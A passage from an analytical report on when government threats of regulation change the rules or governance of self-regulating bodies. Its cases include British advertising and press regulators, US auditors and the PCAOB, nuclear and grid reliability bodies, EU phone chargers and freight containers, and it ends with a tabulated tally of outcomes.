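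### The warnings of 1974

By 1974 the ASA still had only about ten staff and a budget of £50,000, and some critics called it a "toothless watchdog". Shirley Williams, the new minister for consumer protection, and John Methven, head of the new Office of Fair Trading, both criticised it at the Advertising Association's conference in Brighton on 2 May. The Advertising Association's *Half a century of building more trust in advertising* (2024) reports that Williams said the industry couldn't be judge and jury of its own code. Methven said that the ASA ran on a shoestring and that the public knew nothing about it.

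Accounts differ on how directly Methven and Williams threatened the industry. Lord Thomson, who later chaired the ASA, wrote in the ASA's *Annual Report, 1979* that the two had made clear that self-regulation needed "an entirely new dimension" to avoid direct statutory control. Kleinman's magazine report from the following week, in *Perfecting the practice*, is milder. According to Kleinman, Methven wanted state action to supplement the voluntary system, starting with an order on price claims such as "2p off", and Williams hinted that she saw little merit in her own party's plan to tax advertising.

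The speeches still count as an implicit threat. In opposition, Labour had proposed a public consumer authority funded by an advertising levy, and Methven was already preparing to use his legal powers. But Williams belonged to a minority government, which might have struggled to pass a law.

The industry introduced the levy in January 1975, eight months after the speeches. The ASA's *Annual Report 1974-1975* says the ASA wanted £150,000 for its work in the first year and another £150,000 to advertise itself. Its staff almost tripled. Apart from the chairman, the council went from six industry members and six outsiders to four industry members and eight outsiders. Outsiders also joined the panels that examined doubtful advertisements.

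Some improvement would probably have come without the speeches. The industry had just revised its code, the ASA had begun naming offenders, and delegates at the conference admired a Canadian campaign that publicised a similar code. The levy and the new council are easier to credit to the officials, because shortly before the conference the outgoing chairman, Lord Tweedsmuir, had dismissed doubts about the ASA's funding in its *Eleventh Report*. He suggested only one further step towards independence, which was to let the council approve new chairmen.

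The levy was also inexpensive, at only a thousandth of spending on advertising space, so even a small reduction in the chance of a law could justify it. The officials got less when their demands were more expensive. They had asked for more checks before publication, but the ASA said it would be hopelessly uneconomic to check all of the roughly 26 million new display advertisements each year. It also rejected a restriction on cigarette advertising that health officials supported, arguing that only Parliament could properly impose it.

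### Whether advertisements improved

Complaints to the Advertising Standards Authority rose from 516 in 1974–75 to 4,086 the next year, mainly because more people had heard of it. The increase doesn't show whether advertisements became more honest.

Surveys from before and after the reform used different tests, so they don't show that the problem halved. In a study for a European consumer organisation, published around the time of the reform, staff of Britain's Consumers' Association judged 14% of advertisements to be misleading. Their criteria included leaving out important information. In 1978 panels of assessors for the Office of Fair Trading checked nearly 3,000 advertisements and found that 7% broke the industry's code. The ASA accepted fewer than three-fifths of the assessors' adverse findings and put substantial breaches at between one and two per cent. It now says that more than 97%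 of advertisements comply, but that figure comes from its own surveys.

The government kept watching after the reform, and Thomson described the period as a five-year probation. Officials considered making the ASA a statutory body, but the Office of Fair Trading thought this would weaken the industry's commitment and encourage arguments over the letter of the code. In 1980 a working party of officials and industry and consumer representatives endorsed the ASA. It also recommended a power to take defiant advertisers to court, which the Office of Fair Trading gained in 1988. This long scrutiny may have mattered as much as the speeches, since Short and Toffel found that firms under heavy surveillance were more likely to keep their promises.

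The case belongs under "changed governance", and the officials got most of what they wanted. The effect on advertisers' conduct is unknown.

### American pledges on food

The 1974 reform left the industry in charge of writing the codes. This matters less when the public wants companies to stop lying about a profitable product than when it wants them to advertise it less. An honest advertisement for a sugary cereal can still persuade children to eat too much sugar.

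In 2006 American food companies set up the Children's Food and Beverage Advertising Initiative. Its members promised to advertise only healthier products during children's television programmes, but each company defined "healthier" for itself. According to *Trends in Children’s Exposure to Food and Beverage Advertising on Television*, children aged 2 to 11 still saw more than 4,000 food advertisements a year in 2009. Of the products in those advertisements, 84% were high in saturated fat, trans fat, sugar or sodium, as were 98% of those in members' advertisements seen during children's programmes. The companies could therefore keep their promises while advertising little food that an independent nutritionist would call healthy.

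In 2009 Congress asked four federal agencies to study food marketed to children and recommend standards. Their working group published a draft of voluntary nutrition principles in April 2011. David Vladeck of the FTC denied that the agency planned to sue companies that ignored them. He said the group's job was to report to Congress (quoted in Nestle (2011), *How Washington gives marketing to kids a free pass*). The House Republicans' policy committee nevertheless attacked the draft in a briefing as sweeping restrictions under the guise of voluntary principles (RPC (2011)).

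By late September the agencies were working through 29,000 comments and expected to make significant changes, according to Next TV's *IWG Expected to Make Major Changes to Food Marketing, Nutrition Guidelines*. In December Congress used a spending law, described in Nestle's *Congress caves in again. Delays IWG recommendations* (2011), to bar the FTC from spending money to complete the report until the group had analysed the costs and benefits. Unlike a similar provision that House Republicans tried to use against the FASB's fee in 2025, this one survived into the final law. The agencies dropped the proposals.

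While the draft was pending, the companies made one concession. They announced common nutrition criteria, which replaced each member's own in 2014. In an October 2011 *Hearing statement*, a campaigner welcomed this but complained that the industry had written the criteria in private. The timing suggests that the companies wanted to make the federal version look unnecessary, although criticism of their original pledges gave them another reason to act. The episode doesn't count as a threat, because officials had said there would be no penalty for refusing.

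The industry tightened its criteria again in 2020. Jensen, Fleming-Milici and Harris (2023) note in *Are U.S. food and beverage companies now advertising healthy products to children* that until then, heavily advertised products had still failed independent nutrition tests.

### British limits on food advertising

British ministers said they would act if the "nature and balance" of food promotion hadn't changed by early 2007, according to *The role of law in the control of obesity in England*. They had already asked Ofcom, the communications regulator, to consider stricter television rules. Ofcom consulted on several versions in 2006, and in 2007 it restricted advertisements for food high in fat, salt or sugar on children's channels and around programmes aimed at children.

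*Effect of Restrictions on Television Food Advertising to Children* (Adams, Tyrrell and colleagues, 2012) compared every advertisement shown in one British region during two weeks, one six months before the restrictions began and one six months after. It matched each advertisement with the number of people who saw it and the nutritional content of the food. The study found that broadcasters largely obeyed the restrictions. But unhealthy food made up the same share as before of all advertisements seen by children aged 4 to 15, and a larger share of food advertisements, according to a summary of the findings in a later article, *Associations between exposure to advertising of foods high in fats, salt*. Two weeks in one region is a small sample, but the obvious explanation is that children also watch programmes made for adults and families, where companies could still advertise.

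Chile had more success with a broader law. From 2016 it banned television advertisements for unhealthy food around children's programmes and any programme whose audience was at least 20% children under 14. It later banned them at certain times of day as well. *Restricting child-directed ads is effective, but adding a time-based ban is better* compares samples of television from April and May in several years. In 2016, before the law, the average child aged 4 to 12 in the television audience saw about three advertisements a day for restricted products. By 2019 this fell by 73%, to less than one a day. Without a comparison country, the study can't rule out other causes, but a fall this large just after a ban is hard to explain otherwise.

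Self-regulation in Austria seems to have achieved much less. *Children still exposed to high rates of unhealthy food advertising in Austria* (Moll, Meidlinger and colleagues, 2026) examined 360 hours of television on five channels popular with children and teenagers. As the title indicates, children's exposure remained high after the industry adopted voluntary limits.

Britain also had a code rule against advertising unhealthy food in media where more than 25% of the audience was under 16, as described in MFMac's *The UK’s new junk food advertising ban* (2026). Because the limit was a percentage, ads could still reach many children if enough adults were also in the audience. A chocolate company could advertise with an online video seen by 400,000 children and 1.6 million adults, an audience that was 20% children, but not with one seen by 40,000 children and 10,000 adults.

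The Health and Care Act 2022 provided for stricter limits. They were due to start in January 2023, but the government postponed them twice (Pinsent Masons, 2026). Companies promised to follow the rules voluntarily from October 2025, the second of the three start dates, but a House of Lords committee pointed out that nobody could enforce this promise (Taylor Wessing, *HFSS promotion, placement and advertising*, 2026).

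The restrictions finally took effect on 5 January 2026. They ban advertisements for identifiable "less healthy" products on television and on-demand services between 5:30am and 9pm, and in paid online media at any time. Companies can still use billboards and advertise a brand without showing such a product. Campaigners quoted in the BMJ's *Junk food advertising ban “loopholes” need to be closed, campaigners say* think the brand exception weakens the ban considerably.

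The government expects the restrictions to remove up to 7.2 billion calories a year from children's diets and prevent about 20,000 cases of childhood obesity, according to ADPH's *Ban on adverts for less healthy food and drinks comes into force* (2026). Britain has roughly 12 million children under 16, so the calorie reduction averages less than two calories per child per day, though some children would presumably benefit much more than others.

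The food rules belong under "replaced or overridden" because Parliament decided what companies could advertise, but the ASA kept its role. The ASA's *New rules and guidance for less healthy food and drink advertising* explains that CAP wrote the restrictions into its codes and the ASA applies them. A law that replaces an industry's rule can therefore give the self-regulatory body more work, so its staff may have less reason to fear such a law than the food companies do.

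### The last chances of the British press

British governments have warned newspapers for longer than they have warned advertisers. The table lists the main episodes up to the Leveson Inquiry, which followed revelations that journalists had hacked the phones of celebrities and a murdered schoolgirl.

| Inquiry | What the press did | What became of the threat |
|---|---|---|
| Royal Commission, 1947–49 | Created the General Council of the Press in 1953, after an MP introduced a bill for a statutory council | The bill didn't pass |
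| Royal Commission, 1961–62 | Renamed it the Press Council and admitted outsiders | No law |
| Royal Commission, 1974–77 | Gave outsiders half the seats but refused a written code | No law |
| Calcutt Committee, 1990 | Replaced the council with the Press Complaints Commission, which had a code | No law |
| Calcutt review, 1993 | Reformed the commission | The government declined to create the recommended statutory tribunal |
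| Leveson Inquiry, 2011–12 | Created the Independent Press Standards Organisation (IPSO) in 2014 | Parliament passed a costs penalty but ministers never used it |

In 1989 the minister David Mellor warned that the press was drinking in the "last chance saloon". The following year the Calcutt Committee gave newspapers 18 months to show that self-regulation could work. Calcutt's 1993 review concluded that it hadn't, but the newspapers kept the Press Complaints Commission, their self-regulatory body, for another two decades, during which journalists hacked phones.

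Threats of regulation have a fairly good record of changing how the press governs itself. Newspapers created or reformed an organisation after every inquiry in the table. However, these changes didn't prevent serious misconduct, and an industry can set up a series of new organisations to avoid changing what it does.

### The unused costs penalty

After Leveson, Parliament tried to make newspapers join a regulator approved by an independent panel. Section 40 of the Crime and Courts Act 2013 would have let courts make a publisher outside such a regulator pay the other side's legal costs even if the publisher won. If a newspaper spent £200,000 successfully defending a story against someone who spent £150,000 suing it, it would normally recover much of its £200,000. Under section 40, it could have had to pay the full £350,000 unless a judge found good reason to excuse it.

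This was a strong incentive to join, but a minister had to bring the section 40 penalty into force, and none did. In 2018 the government decided not to use it and cancelled the second part of the Leveson Inquiry. According to Pinsent Masons, the government said that 79% of direct respondents to a consultation favoured full repeal and only 7% wanted the penalty fully in force. People who answer consultations aren't a representative sample, and newspapers had an interest in the outcome. Parliament repealed section 40 in the *Media Act 2024*.

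In February 2025, Impress was still the only approved regulator and no national newspaper had joined it, according to the Press Recognition Panel's *Annual Recognition Report* (2025). Many belonged to IPSO, which hasn't sought approval and which the panel says isn't independent or effective enough to qualify. The panel has a stake in the argument because its job is to approve regulators, but the newspapers' refusal is not in dispute. The attempt to make them join an approved regulator therefore failed, although the inquiry did lead them to create a new body.

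### Why the warnings wore out

A government's threat is more credible if it has a reputation for carrying threats out, and an editor can learn from threats that lapse. Suppose an editor thinks there is a 50% chance that governments are willing to regulate the press. A willing government would regulate 80% of the time if the press responded inadequately, and an unwilling one never would. The editor therefore puts the chance of regulation (p0 in the earlier inequality) at 40%.

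If newspapers do too little and the government doesn't regulate, the editor has to lower the estimated chance that governments are willing to regulate from one in two to one in six. This is because an unwilling government would certainly have done nothing, while a willing one would have done nothing only 20% of the time. The chance of regulation if newspapers do too little, p0, then falls to about 13%, and to about 3% after a second threat lapses. If avoiding regulation entirely is worth £10 million to the newspapers, they should give up as much as £4 million after the first warning, but only about £300,000 after the third.

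The example assumes that every government is alike. A new prime minister might be more willing to act, and a scandal as bad as phone hacking can make legislation likely again, as it did in 2013. Officials also lose no credibility if they drop a threat because the target has done what they asked. The ASA's reforms in 1975 were good enough that dropping the threat looked like keeping a promise. By contrast, the government didn't create the tribunal after the 1993 review, even though its own adviser had said that the press had failed.

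The threat of a press law may never have been credible. The LSE Media Policy Project's *Credible Threats?* (2012) argues that concerns about press freedom make such a law so controversial that the threat of one "always sounds hollow". Newspapers also have less commercial reason to behave well than advertisers do. Honest advertisers want to stop dishonest ones, but an intrusive story about a celebrity can sell papers, and competitors may want to print it too. Lord McGregor, who chaired the Royal Commission that reported in 1977, later chaired both the ASA and the first Press Complaints Commission, so a lack of people who understood both systems doesn't explain the difference.

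### The case for restraint

Many people think that governments were right not to carry out these threats. The Committee to Protect Journalists and nine other organisations called for the repeal of section 40 because it could make publishers pay the legal costs of people who sued them and lost (CPJ (2024)). A small newspaper that expected to pay whether it won or lost might drop a true story about a rich businessman who often sues. Lord Black, a Conservative peer, said that section 40 held "a gun to the head" of the free press (Guy Black).

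Supporters of section 40 could reply that it didn't let ministers decide what newspapers printed, and that a newspaper could avoid the penalty by joining an approved regulator. They also questioned the evidence that it would ruin publishers. Inforrm (2024), a blog on media law, reports that the government refused a request for this evidence. The Information Commissioner ordered it to release some of its analysis, but the government answered only in November 2024, six months after the repeal. Politicians may also have had less principled reasons for restraint, since newspapers can help or hurt them at elections. Press Gazette's *Media Bill passed* reports that, during the final debates, one critic called the repeal the result of a "wicked" deal with newspaper owners.

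Protecting press freedom is a good reason not to pass a press law, but it doesn't justify threatening one every decade or two. If a law would do more harm than intrusive reporting, a government shouldn't want newspapers to expect one, because that can make editors cautious about publishing true stories. Ministers could instead have relied more on existing law. Phone hacking was already a crime, and courts eventually sent several journalists to prison for it. But press codes exist mainly to deal with cruel or inaccurate reporting that is legal, which prosecutions can't address.

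## What happened when governments carried out the threat

British governments have repeatedly threatened newspapers with a press law but have never carried out the threat. American auditors avoided regulation in 1977 by agreeing to check one another's work, but Congress replaced their system in 2002.

### Auditors who reviewed each other

After the Penn Central railroad went bankrupt in 1970, some people called for federal regulation of auditors, but nothing came of it, according to Michael (2006), in *Self-Regulation for Safety and Security*. Then investigators learned that companies had bribed foreign officials and hidden the payments from their auditors. In 1977 Senator Lee Metcalf held hearings on whether the auditing profession needed new federal regulation, and the profession created its own regulatory system "as an alternative to legislation". The phrase comes from 2002 Senate testimony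 by Charles Bowsher, the last chairman of the Public Oversight Board, the private body that supervised the system.

Every three years, a firm that audited listed companies had to let another firm review its quality controls. The firms' dues paid for the Public Oversight Board. The threat soon lapsed, and a 1978 bill for a statutory regulator did not pass. Under a five-year limit, this case counts as "changed governance". Bowsher thought the early reviews had brought real improvements.

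But reviewers didn't examine audits under investigation or in litigation, which were presumably among the worst. Disciplinary cases were put on hold until lawsuits ended, often for years, and investigators couldn't compel anyone to testify. GAO's *The Accounting Profession* (2002) describes a fragmented system whose discipline was widely considered ineffective.

The firms also controlled the board's funding. In 2000 the SEC wanted the board to check whether large firms were obeying the rules on independence from their clients. That May the profession refused to pay for these reviews, according to the Public Oversight Board's *Final Annual Report 2001* (2002). The firms then agreed to more limited reviews, but 21 months later the board still hadn't been able to carry them out. An expert panel recommended letting the board set its own budget. Instead, the profession capped the budget at $5.2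 million, though the profession could authorise more.

The firms had little reason to fear a law. Bowsher recalled that in August 2000 neither the board nor the panel thought Congress was likely to create a statutory regulator. The board also couldn't discipline effectively, partly because only a law could give it the power to demand evidence. But the firms could have paid for the reviews without a law, so disbelief in the threat seems the more important cause.

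### The law after Enron

Enron went bankrupt in December 2001, after its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved its accounts. In January, SEC chairman Harvey Pitt announced a plan for a new private regulator, following talks with the accounting profession that excluded the Public Oversight Board. Three days later the board voted to disband. On 1 February the accountants' professional association said it wouldn't oppose a law restricting the consulting work auditors could sell to companies they audited. The largest firms had mostly fought such restrictions in 2000, when conceding them might have won more goodwill.

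A strict law still wasn't certain. In April the House passed a bill that left the hardest decisions to the SEC, and a tougher Senate bill seemed to be stalling. In June the SEC proposed its own plan, citing the old board's "ineffectiveness" as one of its reasons. On 25 June the telephone company WorldCom, another Andersen client, admitted a $3.8 billion accounting fraud. President Bush signed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act on 30 July.

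The act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects audit firms, punishes misconduct and writes auditing standards. The SEC appoints its members and approves its budget and rules. Private firms still do the audits. Michael notes that the House voted 381 to 39 against having federal employees do them. Congress also left accounting standards to the FASB, which was about to revive its stock options rule after the scandals.

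According to the SEC Historical Society's *Auditing the Auditors*, independent oversight took more than 30 years to establish, and it hasn't ended bad auditing. In 2023 PCAOB inspectors found serious deficiencies in 46% of the audits they examined, though they pick riskier audits, so the overall rate is probably lower. In 2019 KPMG paid $50 million to settle a case over staff misconduct that included obtaining secret lists of the audits inspectors planned to examine. Still, investors can now read about many of these failures, whereas Bowsher described the published peer reviews as uninformative.

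### Attempts to abolish or shrink the new board

Only an act of Congress can dissolve the PCAOB (OpenJurist's *15 USC 7211*), a legal protection that its predecessor lacked. In spring 2025 the House Financial Services Committee voted 30–22 along party lines, with Republicans in favor, to dissolve the board and give its work to the SEC (CFO Brew's *House Republicans advance measure to eliminate PCAOB*, 2025). Erica Williams, who chaired the board, argued that the risk of fraud rises when the economy is weak and that this was a bad time for disruption.

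Senate Republicans expected the merger to save about $771 million over ten years, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *PCAOB Gets New Life—For Now—Thanks to the Senate’s Nonpartisan Referee*. That is about $77 million a year, less than a fifth of the board's annual spending, so even supporters assumed that the SEC would need most of the money to do the same work. Republicans had put the merger in a budget bill that the Senate could pass by a simple majority. The Senate's parliamentarian, who advises on its rules, found that the merger didn't qualify for that procedure, and the final act did not include it.

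The SEC could shrink the board without Congress. It appointed a new chair, Demetrios Logothetis, a retired auditor from the large firm EY, and three other new members (JD Supra's *SEC Installs New Chair and Board Members at Auditor Watchdog, PCAOB*). In December 2025 the board voted to cut its budget by 9%, reduce its staff and roughly halve its members' pay, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Votes to Halve Leaders’ Pay, Cut Budget 9%* (2025). The SEC approved the $362 million budget in January. SEC chairman Paul Atkins called the board's mission crucial, but Francine McKenna, who teaches accounting, told CFO Dive that enforcement would suffer most.

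The board has since proposed dropping some of its 2024 quality control rules, including one that required the largest firms to have an outside expert evaluate their systems (Law360's *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*). *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices* (Cohn, 2026) reported in August that the board would close its Office of the Investor Advocate. In November the board approved a $350 million budget for 2027, which the SEC must still approve (Umesh, 2026, *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*). That is about an eighth less than in 2025.

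None of this returns oversight to the audit profession, and even abolishing the public regulator would have moved oversight to the SEC. But audit firms may eventually find the regulator less demanding than it was in 2002.

### Nuclear operators after Three Mile Island

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A presidential commission criticised the industry and its regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), and said the industry should set and police its own safety standards. That December the companies that ran nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO).

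INPO also relies on peer review. About every two years, a team of its staff and experienced people from other companies spends roughly two weeks at each plant. They watch operators work, interview them and check how the plant has dealt with earlier problems, then grade the plant from 1 (the best) to 5. INPO discusses the results with the industry's chief executives, so the head of a badly run plant has to face the others.

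Nuclear companies have a stronger reason than audit firms to be strict with each other. When Andersen collapsed, its rivals picked up many of its clients. If a reactor melts down, the public may turn against all reactors, and federal law makes every operator help pay for damage beyond the plant's own insurance. The maximum contribution was $5 million per reactor in 1979 and is now more than $150 million. The industry's mutual insurer also requires INPO membership and charges less to plants with good grades.

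The NRC's power to close a plant also matters. INPO criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without getting enough improvement. In March 1987 the NRC shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then told the owner's board that the company's recovery plan was inadequate, and its top executives left. INPO's criticism had much more influence once the plant was losing money every day.

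*Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (Simpson, Ortega and Trager, 2025) concludes that industry consortia have been key to better safety in nuclear power and aviation. Consistent with this, unplanned automatic shutdowns fell from about seven a year per American reactor in 1980 to fewer than one by 2000. However, the NRC also tightened its rules after the accident, and owners save money when reactors run without interruption, so the improvement can't all be credited to INPO. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten most of the way through the reactor's steel lid, damage that both INPO and the NRC had missed. INPO also keeps its reports confidential, which may make staff more candid but prevents outsiders from checking how strict the reviews are.

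The case is weak evidence about threats, because no official offered to leave the industry alone if it founded INPO. The companies got stricter federal regulation as well.

### Voluntary rules for the power grid

The electricity industry set up what is now the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) in 1968 to try to avoid a law. After a blackout hit the north-eastern United States and Ontario in 1965, federal officials had proposed a bill that would have given them power over the grid's reliability. The bill didn't pass. NERC wrote rules for keeping the grid stable but couldn't fine companies that broke them.

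That became a bigger problem in the 1990s, when power companies began to compete. Suppose a company can save $2 million a year by trimming fewer trees near its power lines, and this adds $10 million to the expected yearly cost of blackouts across the region. If its own customers and shareholders bear only a tenth of that cost, the company still gains $1 million a year.

Large blackouts in the western states in 1996 led two expert panels to recommend mandatory standards. NERC agreed and asked Congress for a law. The Senate passed a bill in 2000 but the House didn't, and the proposal then stalled in broader energy bills that members opposed for other reasons.

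On 14 August 2003, power lines in Ohio sagged into trees that the company FirstEnergy hadn't cut back far enough. FirstEnergy's alarm system had failed, so its operators didn't realise how serious the problem was, and the outages spread until about 50 million people in the United States and Canada had lost power. Investigators found several violations of NERC's rules. Congress made reliability standards mandatory in 2005, and the first 83 took effect in June 2007, with fines of up to $1 million per violation per day.

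NERC kept its role of writing the standards. Federal regulators can approve them, send them back or order NERC to address a subject, but they don't write their own. NERC had been unable to make its members comply because it had no legal power over them. It knew this and was lobbying for the law, so the delay had little to do with whether anyone believed a threat.

Mandatory standards only protect against the dangers they cover. After a cold spell in 2011 knocked out power plants in Texas and neighbouring states, federal regulators and NERC recommended better protection against freezing but didn't require it. Mandatory cold-weather standards came after plants froze again in February 2021, when more than four million homes and businesses in Texas lost power and over 200 people died.

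### What a disaster changes

Michael defines a crisis as a sudden threat to a system's existence that the system lacks the resources to meet. A government's first response is usually large and visible, partly because the public needs reassurance. Later, the government has to show results and tends to rely on the industry again. After the attacks of September 2001, for example, Congress made federal employees responsible for screening airline passengers, but let private companies apply to take over the work after two years.

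This account describes the audit law well, but Michael chose four crises in which the government did respond, so they can't show how often disasters lead to laws. Penn Central's collapse didn't produce a statutory audit regulator, and the 1996 blackouts didn't produce mandatory grid standards. A disaster probably has the most effect when legislators are already considering a bill. The Senate was already considering a tough audit bill when WorldCom disclosed its accounting fraud, and Congress had debated grid standards for years before the 2003 blackout, which began in Ohio.

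A disaster also makes concessions less useful. It raises the chance of a law if the body refuses to change (p0 in the earlier inequality), but it can raise the chance of one after a concession (p1) almost as much, because legislators want to be seen acting. The accountants' offer of February 2002 may have been sincere, but by then it was very unlikely to prevent a law.

### One charger for every phone

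Governments sometimes carry out a threat even when there has been no disaster, as Britain did with food advertising. The European Commission took 13 years to carry out its threat to regulate phone chargers.

In 2009 phones sold in Europe used about 30 kinds of charger, so people threw away working chargers when they bought a new phone. Günter Verheugen, the industry commissioner, warned manufacturers that he would propose a law if they didn't agree on a common design. That June ten companies, including Nokia, Samsung and Apple, signed an agreement to make internet-capable phones work with Micro-USB chargers. A company could comply by offering an adapter, so Apple could keep its own socket.

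The agreement worked fairly well. The number of charger types fell to three within about a decade. In 2018 half of the chargers sold with phones in the EU had Micro-USB plugs, 29% had the newer USB-C and 21% had Apple's Lightning. But most companies still put a charger in every box, so waste probably fell much less than the number of plug types. The 2009 warning counts as "changed rule" under a five-year limit, and the Commission got most of what it wanted. Some convergence would probably have happened anyway, because USB technology was improving and spreading.

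The agreement expired, and companies couldn't settle on a replacement that satisfied the Commission. In 2018 they offered to adopt USB-C but wanted to keep the right to use their own sockets. Apple had the most to lose from a single socket, since it sold Lightning cables and licensed the design to other manufacturers. It argued that a legal standard would discourage innovation. That concern is reasonable, because a law written in 2009 might have locked in Micro-USB.

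The Commission proposed a law in 2021, and Parliament approved it the next year by 602 votes to 13. The directive has required USB-C on new phones, tablets and several other devices since December 2024, and on laptops since April 2026. It also lets the Commission update the standard as technology changes and requires shops to let customers buy a device without a charger. Apple switched the iPhone to USB-C in September 2023, more than a year before it had to.

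The later talks seem to have failed more because the companies disagreed than because they doubted the threat of a law. Most of them had already given up their own plugs and had little to gain from protecting Apple's. Doubt may still have played some part, since the Commission had talked about a law for years without proposing one.

### The container that nobody adopted

The Commission's attempt to standardise freight containers went much worse. The international shipping container is slightly too narrow for European warehouse pallets, so European transport companies had developed many incompatible alternatives. In the 1990s, firms that combined road and rail transport began to design a common unit in a CEN committee. In May 1997 they reached a preliminary agreement on a long and a short version, which could also be stacked on ships and barges. The long version would hold up to 33 pallets,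 against 25 in a comparable international container.

Meyer (2012) reconstructs what happened next from documents and 18 interviews in *Political Contestation in the Shadow of Hierarchy*. In 2003 the Commission proposed to recognise the design as an official European standard. Using it would be voluntary, but the Commission hinted at further laws if the industry didn't adopt it, and refused to say what those laws would contain. Companies heard rumours that there would be tax incentives and that other containers would be banned after a few years. They took the threat seriously, partly because the Commission's transport department was known for imposing laws on the industry.

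Road hauliers and shipping companies that had ignored the committee now joined it, and the consensus disappeared. CEN never held a vote. Barge operators complained that many of their vessels would lose a quarter of their capacity because only three of the wider units would fit side by side instead of four. They had lacked the time and expertise to take part in the committee, but they could lobby politicians through their trade association.

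The Council of member governments dropped the proposal from its agenda after one round of discussion. Parliament voted to make the unit narrower, so that it would fit into container ships but no longer suit pallets. Opponents also persuaded some Commission officials that each form of transport should become more efficient in its own way, without pressure to move freight off the roads. The Commission withdrew the proposal in March 2008 and reinterpreted its size rules to allow 45-foot containers, which had been slightly too long. Those containers made the proposed unit uncompetitive.

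Meyer argues that a threat can destroy the conditions that made agreement possible. Companies often agree on a standard because those who would object don't bother to attend the talks. Suppose three ladder makers can all accept feet between 50 and 60 centimetres wide. A fourth, whose ladders have to fit into small vans, can't go above 45, but ignores the talks because the standard is voluntary. If a minister threatens to make the standard compulsory, the fourth joins, and no width suits everyone. A law also needs the consent of other institutions, each of which gives opponents another chance to block it. Meyer (2013) adds that opponents can change how people see a policy as well as where officials decide it.

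Héritier and Eckert expected a credible threat to encourage self-regulation. Meyer objects that not all companies want to avoid laws. The road-and-rail firms might have welcomed a law that made their competitors use their container, so the Commission was really threatening the companies outside the committee. In the inequality, L would then be negative for the road-and-rail firms, because they would gain from the regulation.

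The case is a persuasive warning, but Meyer may be too confident that self-regulation was succeeding before the threat. Six years after the preliminary agreement, there was still no final standard. The barge operators also had a real problem, and they might have refused to use the container even if CEN had approved it. The threat was believed, and it exposed a disagreement the committee had avoided by leaving people out. The Commission could have recognised the standard and promised to keep it voluntary, which would have given opponents less reason to fight it. The road-and-rail firms might then at least have had a common container for their own trade.

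## How often threats worked, and under which conditions

A threat did harm in the container episode but worked well with the crib standard. Individual cases can support any view on threats, so they need counting together.

The table covers 30 threats that have ended. A fallback counts as ready if the threatener could use it without a new law or a rule written from scratch. The word in brackets shows how much of their demand the officials got. "Some" includes cases where an industry set up a voluntary body to avoid a statutory one.

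| Year | Threatener | Body | Demand | Fallback ready | Deadline | Outcome | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1952 | British MP | Newspapers | Accept a statutory council | No | None | Changed governance (some) | Stricter |
| 1962 | Royal Commission | Press council | Admit outsiders | No | None | Changed governance (most) | Stricter |
| 1967 | US officials | Electricity industry | Accept federal oversight | No | None | Changed governance (some) | Stricter |
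| 1974 | British officials | ASA | More money and independence | No | None | Changed governance (most) | Stricter |
| 1977 | US senator | Auditors | Accept federal oversight | No | None | Changed governance (some) | Stricter |
| 1977 | Royal Commission | Press Council | More outsiders, written code | No | None | Changed governance (some) | Stricter |
| 1990 | Calcutt Committee | Newspapers | Make self-regulation work | No | 18 months | Changed governance (some) | Stricter |
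| 1991 | Senator Levin | FASB | Expense stock options | No | None | Changed rule (some) | Stricter |
| 1993 | Calcutt review | Press Complaints Commission | Accept a statutory tribunal | No | None | Changed governance (some) | Stricter |
| 1993 | US senators | FASB | Drop options proposal | No | None | Changed rule (most) | Looser |
| 1996 | US product safety agency | ASTM | Safer cribs | No | None | Changed rule (most) | Stricter |
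| 1997 | Members of Congress | FASB | Drop derivatives rule | No | None | No change | – |
| 2000 | Members of Congress | FASB | Keep old merger method | No | None | No change | – |
| 2000 | US product safety agency | ASTM | Safer bed rails | Yes | None | Changed rule (most) | Stricter |
| 2002 | Congress | Auditors | Accept independent oversight | No | None | Replaced | Stricter |
| 2003 | US House | FASB | Drop options rule | No | None | No change | – |
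| 2003 | European Commission | CEN | Common freight container | No | None | No change | – |
| 2004 | British ministers | Advertising code bodies | Fewer unhealthy food adverts | Yes | Early 2007 | Overridden | Stricter |
| 2005 | US Commerce Department | ICANN | Hold back .xxx | Yes | None | Changed rule (most) | Neither |
| 2005 | Group of governments | ICANN | Share control | No | None | No change | – |
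| 2008 | EU finance ministers | IASB | Let banks reclassify assets | Yes | End of month | Changed rule (all) | Looser |
| 2009 | House subcommittee | FASB | Relax rules on bank losses | No | 3 weeks | Changed rule (most) | Looser |
| 2009 | EU finance ministers | IASB | Copy American loss rules | No | None | Changed rule (some) | Mixed |
| 2009 | European Commission | Phone makers | Common charger | No | None | Changed rule (most) | Neither |
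| 2012 | FTC | Advertisers, W3C | Honour Do Not Track | No | End of year | Change on paper | – |
| 2012 | Group of governments | ICANN | Give states control | No | None | No change | – |
| 2013 | British Parliament | Newspapers | Join an approved regulator | Yes | None | Changed governance (some) | Stricter |
| 2018 | European Commission | Phone makers | One socket | No | None | Overridden | Neither |
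| 2020 | California attorney general | ICANN | Refuse .org sale | Yes | None | Changed rule (all) | Neither |
| 2022 | European Commission | ETSI | New voting rules | No | None | Overridden | Neither |

The 1995 options standard appears twice because it was stricter than the 1972 rule but looser than the board's 1993 draft. ICANN's decisions on .xxx and .org count as rule changes, although each concerned a single case.

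Four threats are still pending. The House has threatened the FASB's fee, the SEC has threatened the international board, and the Commission has threatened CEN and CENELEC twice, with common specifications for AI and with the 2026 bill. The table also leaves out episodes that involved no threat of new regulation, such as the IETF's wiretapping debate, and it leaves out the pub companies because they don't write technical rules.

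### The share that worked

Ten of the 30 threats (33%) worked under a strict definition, which requires that the body changed its rules or governance and that officials got most or all of what they demanded. Twenty (67%) worked under a loose definition, which counts any change by the body, even one made only on paper. Under both definitions, a threat failed if the government replaced the body's rule with its own.

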